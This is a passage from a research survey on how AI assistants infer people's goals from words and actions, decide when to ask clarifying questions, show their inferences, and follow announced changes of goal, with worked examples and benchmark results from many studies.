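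Even doing nothing can be informative in such a game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking task in which the person sometimes waits because taking an ingredient might confuse the robot. When she waits, the robot infers that she does not want soup, since she would otherwise have taken tomatoes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies needs to consider only the current situation and the robot's estimate of the person's goal, however long the history. Computing that estimate is still difficult, because what the robot learns from one action depends on the person's entire strategy, including what she would have done with other goals (*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, 2026). Her best strategy in turn depends on how the robot will interpret her. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms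 for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the pair's average score approaches at least 63% of the best joint strategy's score.

### How CLIPS interprets a request

Most practical systems simplify the game by fixing a model of the person and working out only the robot's side. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, do this with a method called CLIPS, which uses both actions and language. It works as follows:

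1. The robot lists the possible goals and gives each the same probability.
2. For each goal, it works out a plan for *both* parties, because it assumes the person has planned for both. The plan is Boltzmann-rational, so cheaper pairs of actions are more probable:

$$\pi(a^H, a^R \mid s) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\, \hat Q_g(s, a^H, a^R)\big)$$

Here $\hat Q_g$ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after those two actions. The robot considers 33 values of $\beta$, from 1/8 to 32.

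3. The person carries out her part of the plan and expects the robot to do the rest.
4. She may also put part of the plan into words. To model this, CLIPS runs the plan forward, keeps the actions worth mentioning (handing over a key, but not walking across the room) and picks a few of them at random.
5. A language model scores how probable her exact sentence would be as a way of expressing those actions. CLIPS adds up the scores over all the selections she might have been expressing, weighting each by how likely it is under the plan.
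6. The robot multiplies the likelihoods of her words and actions to update its goal estimate.

The language model therefore only supplies numbers, such as the 0.05 and 0.6 for "pass the pot", and does not determine what the cook wants.

In one test, a person needs two red keys to reach a red gem but asks for only one. CLIPS picks up both, because someone whose plan needs two red keys might plausibly ask for only one. In another test, someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" Her words identify the objects, and the plates show how many she needs.

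CLIPS makes a weaker independence assumption than the calculation at the start of this section. It treats words and actions as independent given the plan and the current situation. If the cook is already holding the bowl, fetching it isn't part of the remaining plan, so CLIPS gives a low probability to her asking for it. However, CLIPS assumes she picks at random which parts of the plan to mention, so it can't represent someone who leaves out "fresh" because the bowl has made it obvious.

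### The robot's own actions are not evidence

The plan in step 2 also covers the robot's actions, so the robot can mistakenly treat its own behaviour as evidence of the cook's goal. Suppose the robot has been standing still since the cook came in. If she were making a stew, the joint plan would have it fetching water and chopping meat, so it would have only a 20% chance of standing still at each step. A salad needs less help, so the chance would be 80%. If the robot counts its own behaviour as evidence, it multiplies the odds of salad by four at every step, and after three steps it has gone from 50:50 to 98% salad without the cook doing anything.

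Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a failure in earlier methods. An assistant that hasn't moved can infer that the person's goal needs no help, which gives it even less reason to move. An outside observer could reasonably use both parties' actions to infer the goal, since both may know the plan. But the assistant chose its own actions without knowing the goal, so they aren't evidence of what it is.

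The remedy is to leave the likelihood of the robot's actions out of the update:

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{history}) \propto P(g, \pi)\prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\,P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues express this with the "do" operator from the study of causation, which marks an action as one the robot took rather than one it observed. How she responds to the robot's actions still counts as evidence. For example, the robot can't infer that she wants stew from a pot it put beside her itself, but it can treat her pushing the pot away as evidence that she doesn't.

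### Helping before the goal is certain

With salad at 38% and stew at 62%, the robot can already help. It passes the pot, since she asked for it and would presumably use it for either dish. Then it has to choose what to fetch next. CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost, which means averaging each action's cost over the possible goals. Suppose these are the minutes until dinner is ready:

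| Robot fetches | If salad | If stew | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | 10 | 16 | 13.7 |
| Stock | 16 | 10 | 12.3 |
| Onions, which go in both | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |

The robot fetches the onions, although they aren't the best choice for either dish. It would fetch the stock if the probability of stew rose above two thirds. CLIPS behaved the same way when a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two. It chose the door that led to both gems she might have wanted.

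This rule compares options as if the goal will be known after the next step, so it never selects an action just to learn more. CLIPS also can't ask questions.

### How well it works

An earlier study, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), tested whether people combine words and actions in a similar way. In it, 120 participants watched animations of a person and a robot working together to reach one of four gems. Half also saw an instruction at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Those who saw this instruction thought the green gem was less likely to be the goal, because the person could have reached it without help, and the red gem less likely too, because it was closer to another door.

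Before anyone had moved, participants gave the correct gem an average probability of 51% with instructions and 23% without. The figures were 56% and 44% by the middle of the animation, and 94% and 92% by the end. The instructions helped most at the start, and the actions eventually made the goal clear with or without them.

A model much like CLIPS produced estimates that correlated with people's at 0.965 when both had the instructions and 0.925 when neither did. When only people had the instructions, the correlation fell to 0.87. Ying and colleagues chose the noise setting that fitted people's estimates best, though most other settings also fitted well. They also found that a person standing idle for a few extra steps could distort the model's estimates.

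To test CLIPS as an assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems with keys, doors and four gems, and 25 problems set in a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible goals. They compared it with versions of CLIPS that used only words or only actions, with a literal assistant that carried out the instruction as efficiently as possible, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that could read images. They also asked 100 people to judge the gem problems.

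| | Probability given to the right gem | Share of the right help chosen | Steps needed, relative to CLIPS | Probability given to the right household goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 1.00 | 63% |
| Words only | 55% | 83% | 1.26 | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 40% | 1.68 | 25% |
| Literal assistant | – | 54% | 1.55 | – |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 37% | – | – |
| People | 67% | 85% | – | – |

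Combining words and actions clearly worked better than using either alone. The size of the advantage depends on the test problems, though, and many were designed to have ambiguous or incomplete instructions. The simulated person also followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do, and the researchers specified by hand which actions people would mention. GPT-4V's score, now mainly of historical interest, was little better than the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because it had trouble working out routes from a picture of the maze, while CLIPS received an exact description.

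### Working out the intention first

A system can also make the goal explicit without calculating likelihoods. FISER, a method developed by Wan and colleagues, first predicts what the person wants the robot to do, such as hand over a particular book, and then plans the robot's movements. They tested it on HandMeThat, a text-based household in which a simulated person does some tidying or cooking, stops and makes one request.

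HandMeThat has four levels of difficulty. At level 1 the request is clear. At level 2 the person's earlier actions settle what it means. Level 3 also requires the robot to consider what else the person could have said. Suppose the only coat in the room is on the sofa with a book, there are more books elsewhere in the room, and either a coat or a book would be useful. "Could you pass that from the sofa?" then probably refers to the book, since someone who wanted the coat wouldn't need to say where it was. At level 4 the request stays ambiguous whatever the robot considers.

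The table shows how often each method did what the person wanted. Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo had instructions tailored to the task.

| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, intention first | Small trained model | Small trained model, intention first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 82% | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| 2 | 80% | 25% | 36% | 55% | 74% |
| 3 | 40% | 13% | 18% | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 30% | 9% | 17% | 38% | 43% |

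Predicting the intention first helped both models at every level where the request was ambiguous. For the small model, training the two stages separately also worked better at every level than training them together.

The small model outscored people at levels 3 and 4, probably because it had trained on thousands of requests from the same simulated person and learned that person's habits. GPT-4 Turbo scored low partly because it had not learned those habits. When the person was making soup, it once handed over a radish because some soups contain radish, but this counted as an error since no soup in HandMeThat does.

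### When nobody can list the goals

The cook example, like the radish example, shows the weakness of a fixed list of goals. The robot considers only salad and stew, so any other dish stays at zero probability whatever the cook does. Reaching for the bowl suggests salad and asking for the pot suggests stew, and the robot ends up at 38% for salad and 62% for stew. But someone making potato salad needs both the bowl and the pot. Suppose such a cook is as likely to reach for the bowl as one making a green salad, and as likely to ask for the pot as one making a stew. If the robot had included potato salad and given all three dishes the same initial probability, potato salad would now be at 82%. Even if it had started at 5%, it would have risen to 32%.

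With training, an assistant can handle an enormous list of possible goals if the goals have a regular form. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than $10^{400}$ possible designs. The assistant used only the person's actions, and a neural network predicted the rest of the house from what was already there. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant cut the person's actions from 200 to 158, while the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. If the assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the others at that height. However, every goal was a grid of blocks, and a request for something like dinner has no such standard form.

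Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, drop the fixed list of goals. In their open-universe assistance games, a person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during the conversation, and the reward is the number of current goals the system has satisfied. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and later rule out dairy.

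No system can calculate probabilities over everything a person could possibly want, so Ma and colleagues leave the work to language models. Their method, GOOD, uses one to propose candidate sets of goals in plain words, remove those that no longer fit and weigh the rest. In the more careful of its two versions, the model repeatedly compares two candidates and says which is more likely, given the conversation. The winner gets two points for winning and the loser two points for losing. After adding one to each total, GOOD scores a candidate by

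$$\frac{\text{winning points}}{\text{winning points} + \text{losing points}}$$

and acts on those that reach 85% after enough comparisons. A candidate that wins its first three comparisons scores 7/8, or 87.5%, and passes. If it also loses one, it needs eight wins to pass.

These scores aren't Bayesian probabilities. They don't add up to one, and because GOOD makes only 30% of the possible comparisons, two incompatible goals can both reach 87.5%. It would therefore be a mistake to use them to calculate an expected cost, as CLIPS does with its probabilities. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal or that its estimates settle on the right answer.

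The weakest step seems to be proposing the goals, because comparing candidates can't help if the right one is missing. Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included rewordings of the correct answer, comparing pairs ranked one of those rewordings first every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate was right about 60% of the time. When a model had to come up with the candidates itself, comparing pairs was right only 33% of the time, no better than the other methods. These questions had known answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to conversations with shoppers.

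GOOD also learns only from what people say. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a method that also used the cook's actions and planned ahead, in a simulated kitchen where the robot had no list of recipes. GOOD guessed the recipe about as often as the other method (57% against 58%), but it made an average of 13.4 mistakes per meal, while the other method made 4.9.

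### Giving a model the whole record

A designer could skip all of this by giving a current language model everything the person has said and done and letting it choose the next action. This approach needs no list of goals. The model also processes the words and actions together, so the designer doesn't have to assume that they are independent, and it may well infer why a cook holding a bowl doesn't say "fresh".

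Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with this approach in four settings: grocery shopping, a household robot, writing code and fixing software bugs. The baseline was GPT-5.4 mini, given the full conversation. In each setting, at least one version of GOOD did as well or better on the finished task, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The gaps were larger for the robot and for coding than for groceries, where many baskets would have satisfied the shopper.

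The comparison favours GOOD because GOOD had several configurations and the baseline had only one. Language models also played the users and did most of the grading. GOOD's much higher interpretability score is uninformative, since the grading rules penalised any system that didn't display its goals.

Having the model write down what it thinks the person wants before it acts is a smaller change with better evidence behind it. This helped GPT-4 Turbo in HandMeThat and much newer models in Xu and colleagues' household tests. Neither result depends on Bayes' rule. None of these studies compares a CLIPS-style calculation with a current model that has the whole record.

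For now, the full calculation makes most sense when there are few goals, the costs are known and the system has to act on uncertain estimates, as with a kitchen robot and a fixed menu. For open-ended requests, a designer would do better to give the model the whole record and have it list several possible goals, with the evidence for each. If the model also gives each goal a percentage, the designer needs to check those percentages against what people turn out to want before a system uses them to choose an action.

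Language models may fall into a trap similar to the idle robot's. Ma and colleagues note that these models often make confident assumptions early in a conversation and fail to recover from them. One possible reason is that the record contains the model's earlier guesses alongside what the user said. Molinaro and colleagues propose marking what the system inferred, which could reduce that risk if the designer also tells the model not to count those entries as evidence.

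## Deciding when to ask, and showing the person what was inferred

An agent that isn't sure what a person wants can ask, and the answer turns an inferred goal into a stated one. But *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking during a long task: the question interrupts the person, the work may stop until they reply, and too many questions make them trust the agent less.

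An agent should ask a question when it expects the answer to prevent more loss than asking causes.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let a wrong ticket cost the traveller 10 units and a question cost her 2, and assume that her answer settles what she wants. If the agent is 60% sure of the right ticket, its expected loss from buying now is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Asking costs only 2, so it should ask. At 85%, the expected loss is 1.5, so it should buy. With a fully informative answer, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below

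$$p^* = 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the question and $L$ is the cost of a wrong action. Here that is 80%. The threshold rises when the action is hard to undo:

| What the agent is about to do | Cost if wrong | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| Put a flight on hold | 3 | 33% |
| Buy a ticket she can change for a fee | 10 | 80% |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | 50 | 96% |

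With only two tickets to choose from, the agent is always at least 50% sure of one of them, so it never needs to ask before placing a hold. The 75% estimate from the pragmatic reading of "cheapest" would be high enough for a hold but too low for either purchase.

A question also has to be able to change what the agent does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate the benefit of a question $q$ as

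$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action under the current goal estimate $b$, and $b_y$ is the estimate after answer $y$. In the kitchen, the robot's best choice was to fetch onions, which would have dinner ready in 12 minutes whichever dish the cook was making. If it knew the dish, it could fetch lettuce for the salad or stock for the stew and have dinner ready in 10, so asking "salad or stew?" is worth two minutes. The same question is worth nothing before the robot passes the pot, because the cook has asked for the pot and would use it for either dish.

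Dong and colleagues compared this value-of-information rule with agents that asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a set level of confidence. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. The best setting for the other agents depended on the penalty for each question, ranging from stopping at 90% confidence when the penalty was low to asking nothing when it was high. Across all tests, the value-of-information rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It fell short at the two highest penalties in the mixed test, where it asked too many questions. The rule also relies on probabilities supplied by a language model, and errors in them make the calculated value of a question wrong.

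If the person can easily correct a mistake, an agent can learn what they want by acting instead of asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) include what the agent would learn from a correction when calculating whether it should ask. When simulated users could easily correct an answer, the agent often calculated that asking first had no benefit. In household planning, where it did need to ask, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

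### Asking while the person works

A robot that is watching someone cook can often wait for the next movement instead of asking. BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference), the method that Ghose and colleagues compared with GOOD, weighs its uncertainty about the recipe against the cost of interrupting. That cost is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several in a row. The robot asks when

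$$H(g) > C_q(t)\,\log n$$

where $H(g) = -\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$ is the entropy of its goal estimate, $n$ is the number of goals it considers plausible, and $C_q(t)$ is the current cost of interrupting. Since $\log n$ is the highest possible entropy, the rule compares the cost with the robot's uncertainty as a share of the maximum. With salad at 60% and stew at 40%, that share is 97%. At 85% and 15%, it is 61%. A robot with a current cost of 0.8 would ask in the first case but not in the second.

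BALI chooses a question by estimating how much uncertainty each candidate would remove, averaged over the possible answers. For example, "Warm or chilled?" is a good question when the robot is unsure whether the person wants oatmeal or a parfait.

In 967 simulated meals, where the robot had no list of recipes, asking questions raised the share of correct guesses from 57.5% to 75.2% and cut mistakes from 4.9 to 4.1 per meal. With a larger language model, 78.9% of guesses were correct and the robot made 3.1 mistakes per meal. It asked roughly two questions per meal. Ghose and colleagues also report that its last wrong guess came 6–7% of the way through the meal on average, which is hard to reconcile with guesses that were right only 79% of the time. When the robot knew all 30 recipes and had many examples of how people make them, asking questions eliminated the few mistakes it still made.

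The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds. The only tests with real people were three meals with members of the research group, where the robot took 12–14 seconds to compute each step. BALI's rule for when to ask also ignores how serious a mistake would be, so it treats fetching a spoon the same as pouring milk into the wrong dish.

### What people think is unavoidable

BALI is used to find out which goal a person has. But an agent can know the goal and still miss something the person expected to happen along the way. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist also wants to see the city centre, but doesn't mention it because they don't know about the metro and think every route goes through the centre. The agent sends them by metro, so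 they don't see it.

A place that every path to the goal passes through is called a bottleneck. The city centre is a bottleneck on the tourist's mental map but not on the agent's. Tulli and colleagues assume that any stop the tourist wants but didn't mention is a bottleneck on the tourist's map. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent considers the maps the tourist might have in mind and finds the bottlenecks on each. To test a place, it attaches a heavy penalty to it and checks whether going to the museum is still worthwhile. If it isn't, every path must pass through that place.
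2. Using its own map, the agent works out which of these places it can include in a single route.
3. If it can include them all, it does so and asks nothing.
4. If it can't, it begins with the places that no route can include. It can't avoid these questions, because if the tourist wants even one of those places, no route will do.
5. It then picks the questions that minimise the expected number still to come. It stops when one route covers everything the tourist might still want, or when it knows that no such route exists.

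Suppose the candidates are the river, the centre and the port, and the port is closed. The agent asks only about the port. If the tourist doesn't need to see it, the agent plans a route across the river and through the centre without finding out whether those matter. This saves two questions but may cause a pointless detour, since the method never asks an extra question to shorten the route.

On grids of 64 squares, the method needed an average of 3.2 questions in three of the four test environments, compared with 11.6 when asking about every bottleneck. In the fourth, which had few bottlenecks, it saved no questions. Finding the questions took about five minutes even on these small grids.

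In a study of 54 people, 68.5% said they would rather buy a robot that asked one targeted question than one that asked about every location or action. The second robot asked 22 questions in one scenario and five in the other. The study didn't include a robot that asked nothing, so it doesn't show whether people prefer one question to none. The method also assumes that people always answer correctly, but only 68% of the participants' answers matched the best plan.

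### Do current agents ask at the right time?

Most language-model agents decide whether to ask without calculating the value of a question, and they often carry on when they should ask. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a test that replaced the task description with "xxxx" and gave the agent the option of asking what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, took an ordinary action instead of asking in 37% to 95% of its responses, depending on the environment. Some of these actions were reasonable, because the earlier steps had made the next one fairly obvious.

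*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 computer tasks. It tested five recent models in four harnesses (programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees), for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, but the researchers estimated how the agents would have done with answers by substituting results from runs with full instructions.

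| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Background, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The limits on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the limits were missing, agents finished as many tasks as before but nearly always broke a rule they had not been told. The agents rarely asked questions, so answers would have helped little. An agent that asks only when it is stuck will seldom ask about limits, because it can keep working without them, whereas a missing goal tends to stop it. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. They asked in 27% of runs with one harness and in 9–11% with the other three.

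A vague request may be more dangerous than one that is obviously missing a detail. Pu and colleagues found that agents often guessed confidently when given phrases like "the file", but could notice that something was missing when the detail was deleted altogether. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but they were estimated to do better with the missing goal once someone answered their questions.

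Agents that do ask often do so too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task. They expected its value to shrink as the agent committed itself:

$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

where $C(t)$ is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing detail. In one set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks without the information. They reached 78% if they received it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Information about which data to use kept its value until about halfway, probably because agents can find some of it by looking around.

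When the agents could decide whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better, but more reasoning doesn't seem to be enough. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

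### Questions that don't help

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask when unsure either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested how much asking questions helps a coding agent fix software faults when the reports are incomplete. The agent fixed 22.4% of the faults without asking and 41.6% with the full report. When GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, the agent fixed 35.6%. It fixed 36.8% when a much smaller model, trained to ask about things that matter and that users can answer, asked an average of 3.0.

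Even then, users could answer only about 37% of either model's questions, judging by what the full reports contained. Real users may know more or less than they wrote. Someone who reports strange spaces in a PDF can send a screenshot but probably can't say which internal typesetting command produced them. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking.

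A person may also be unable to answer because they have no preference yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. An agent can therefore often learn more by showing a traveller two itineraries than by asking how long a layover she would accept.

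Frontier models rarely help people work out what they want. Saracay and colleagues built a shopping test in which simulated customers learn what they want only if the agent shows or explains the right things. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given all the customer's preferences at the start, but after five turns of conversation the customer ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. In conversation, no model exceeded 56% in any product category.

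A person may also make up an answer on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence from psychology that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever comes to mind. For example, they choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than about a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. The sweater study counted any written preference as a success, so some of that 85% may have been preferences constructed in this way.

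Asking is less useful when the person's answers are unreliable. Suppose the agent is 60% confident in its guess, the losses are the same as before, and the traveller's answer is right only 70% of the time. Acting without asking has an expected loss of 4. Asking has an expected loss of 5, with 2 from the question itself and 3 from the chance that the agent still chooses wrongly. Asking is better only if her answer is right more than 80% of the time. The agent can check her answer by asking again later in different words, but she then has to answer another question.

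Designers can screen out some poor questions in advance. For the user study in *Is That Clear?* (2026), GPT-5 wrote three candidates for each question, and two researchers kept the one they rated best at drawing out a preference that could change the advice. They did this because earlier research had linked the quality of such questions to users' engagement and satisfaction.

### Showing the person what the system believes

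Instead of asking, a system can show what it thinks the person's goal is and let them object. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this in a game with 279 people. The player walked to one of four stations, and an AI partner had to work out which one and bring the right tool. Some players could always see which stations the partner still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and the rest couldn't see it.

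The display did not significantly change the number of steps, the time taken, the mental workload or the players' satisfaction scores. The evidence that it improved players' view of the collaboration comes from their written comments. Of the players without the display, 36% said the partner's behaviour was confusing, while 49% of those who always saw the display described deliberately trying to influence the partner. ChatGPT identified these themes and one of the researchers checked them, so the comments are much weaker evidence than the scores.

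Players who try to influence the partner are no longer just walking to a station, and the partner's inference method did not account for that. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem with a robot arm that tries to help as a person steers it by joystick. In tests with 25 people online and 10 in person, people steered less when they could see the robot's estimate of their goal. They tended to let go of the joystick when the estimate was right and correct the robot when the estimate was wrong.

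The researchers changed the robot's model of the person to match. In the usual model, a push $a$ from position $s$ towards goal $g$ has a cost of

$$Q = \text{dist}(s + a, g) - \text{dist}(s, g) + \lVert a \rVert$$

which is the change in distance to the goal plus the effort. With the display, they multiply the effort $\lVert a \rVert$ by $b(g)$, the probability the robot shows for that goal. Effort then seems wasteful if the robot already has the right goal and worthwhile if it doesn't.

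Suppose the screen shows an 80% probability that the person wants the fork and 20% that they want the spoon, and the person can either let go or push one unit straight towards what they want. In the usual model, the effort of pushing cancels the progress, so the person is equally likely to let go whichever they want, and the robot learns nothing when they do. In the new model, with $\beta = 3$ in the Boltzmann formula, someone who wants the fork lets go 35% of the time, while someone who wants the spoon lets go only 8% of the time. Letting go therefore raises the probability of the fork from 80% to 94%.

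Twelve people then used the arm for three kitchen tasks. With the new model they gave fewer joystick inputs than with the display alone, and they rated the robot as better at predicting their goals. The new version also took more control whenever someone let go, which by itself would reduce inputs, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of better inference.

A booking agent could show the traveller a note such as "avoids long layovers (inferred)" and treat her silence as evidence that the note is correct. If the agent is 75% sure of the note and she would correct a mistake nine times out of ten, her silence raises its confidence to 97%. If she would correct a mistake only three times out of ten, its confidence rises to 81%, and if she never reads the notes, it stays at 75%.

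## Following a change of goal that the person announces

Suppose the traveller has read the agent's notes, confirmed them all, and then writes that she would rather fly on Saturday. The agent's estimate was right until then but is now out of date. People also change their minds without saying so, which is harder to notice, but tests from 2026 show that language models often fail to act even on changes stated as plainly as this one.

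### Four kinds of change

In the earlier notation, a goal consists of an outcome $o$ and a set $R$ of requirements. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines three changes to $R$. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) describes a fourth change, to the task itself.

| Change | What happens to the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | $R$ becomes $R \cup \{r\}$ | "I also need a checked bag" |
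| Replace | $R$ becomes $(R \setminus \{r\}) \cup \{r'\}$ | "Saturday instead of Friday" |
| Withdraw | $R$ becomes $R \setminus \{r\}$ | "Forget the window seat" |
| Switch task | $o$ changes and part of $R$ carries over | "Now find me a hotel there" |

A requirement is active if the person asked for it and it is still in force, and superseded if she has since replaced or withdrawn it. The conversation contains both kinds, because earlier requests stay in it when she changes her mind. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecPath* that neither remembering everything nor following the latest message is enough. An agent that remembered everything would try to book both Friday and Saturday, and one that followed only the latest message would forget that she wants the cheapest flight.

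Some apparent additions only reveal what the person already wanted. If the traveller says she forgot to mention a checked bag, she needed it from the start. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a test for coding agents, separates such disclosures from authorised revisions of the goal itself. The agent booking her trip adds the bag either way, but the difference affects how it should treat older evidence. If she has always disliked long layovers and only now says so, her past bookings are still evidence of her current goal, but if she has only just started to mind them, those bookings reflect a goal she no longer has.

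### What the person leaves out

When people announce a change of goal, they usually state only what has changed. In one of Tack and colleagues' database dialogues, the user has been asking for a list of bank customers and then says, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The system has to work out that the count should still cover only women born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov.

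A change of goal often cancels some of the earlier conditions, though it cancelled none in that example. Suppose the agent finds the traveller a Friday flight that lands at 11 p.m. and suggests a hotel next to the airport, and she agrees. Then she writes, "Make it Saturday morning." She doesn't mention anything else. The price presumably still matters. She no longer needs the room for Friday night, since she won't be in Lisbon. It is less clear whether she still wants a hotel next to the airport, because the agent suggested it only because of the late landing, but she may have come to like the idea.

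Let the agent be 90% sure that she agreed to the airport hotel only because of the late landing, and so no longer wants it. Someone who no longer wants it might leave it unmentioned 60% of the time, trusting the agent to notice. Someone who still wants it might leave it unmentioned 90% of the time. After her message, the probability that she no longer wants it is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.86$$

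Her silence about the hotel is only weak evidence that she still wants it. An agent that treats every requirement as active until she cancels it would still book her a room near the airport.

Older AI programs called truth maintenance systems record which reasons support each conclusion. When a reason is withdrawn, they check whether another still supports the conclusion. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether ten language models with downloadable weights do the same. The models had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. They all chose correctly at first. The user then withdrew the priority. When that left a different candidate in first place, the models were right 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same,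 they were right only 46.7% of the time. Brief written reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%.

So a model can also drop too much. It seems to abandon a conclusion when one reason for it is removed, and an agent that does this might respond to "Make it Saturday morning" by dropping her request for a hotel altogether.

### How much accuracy models lose

Tack and colleagues built their test by working backwards from problems with known answers. The last message in each dialogue completes the original problem, so the original answer is still the right one. The earlier messages lead up to it with details that arrive late, wrong values that the user later corrects, and related tasks that the user asks for first. In the main test each of these happens twice, which makes six changes over seven messages. (The late details are strictly disclosures, since the goal itself stays the same.)

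The table compares some of the nine models' accuracy when the whole problem came in one message with their accuracy after the six changes.

| Model | School mathematics | Database queries | Research questions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
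| GPT 5.1 | 98.0% → 82.0% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also fell to zero in coding. The coding scores reflect the limit on tool calls as much as how well the models understood the person's goals, so a zero doesn't mean that a model misunderstood every request. The usual limit was 100 tool calls per message, and several agents, including GPT 5.1, ran out. They used nearly all of their calls to search through files, and less than 4% to run or edit code. DeepSeek V3.2, whose coding score didn't fall, was allowed 200 calls because Tack and colleagues had noticed that it hit the limit more easily.

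Switching tasks lowered performance most in mathematics and database queries. GPT 5.5 solved 97.0% of the mathematics problems after two corrections and no other changes, but 87.5% after two task switches. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each message what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time after two corrections and 82% after two switches. A switch is probably harder because the model has to discard most of the old task and keep the few details that carry over.

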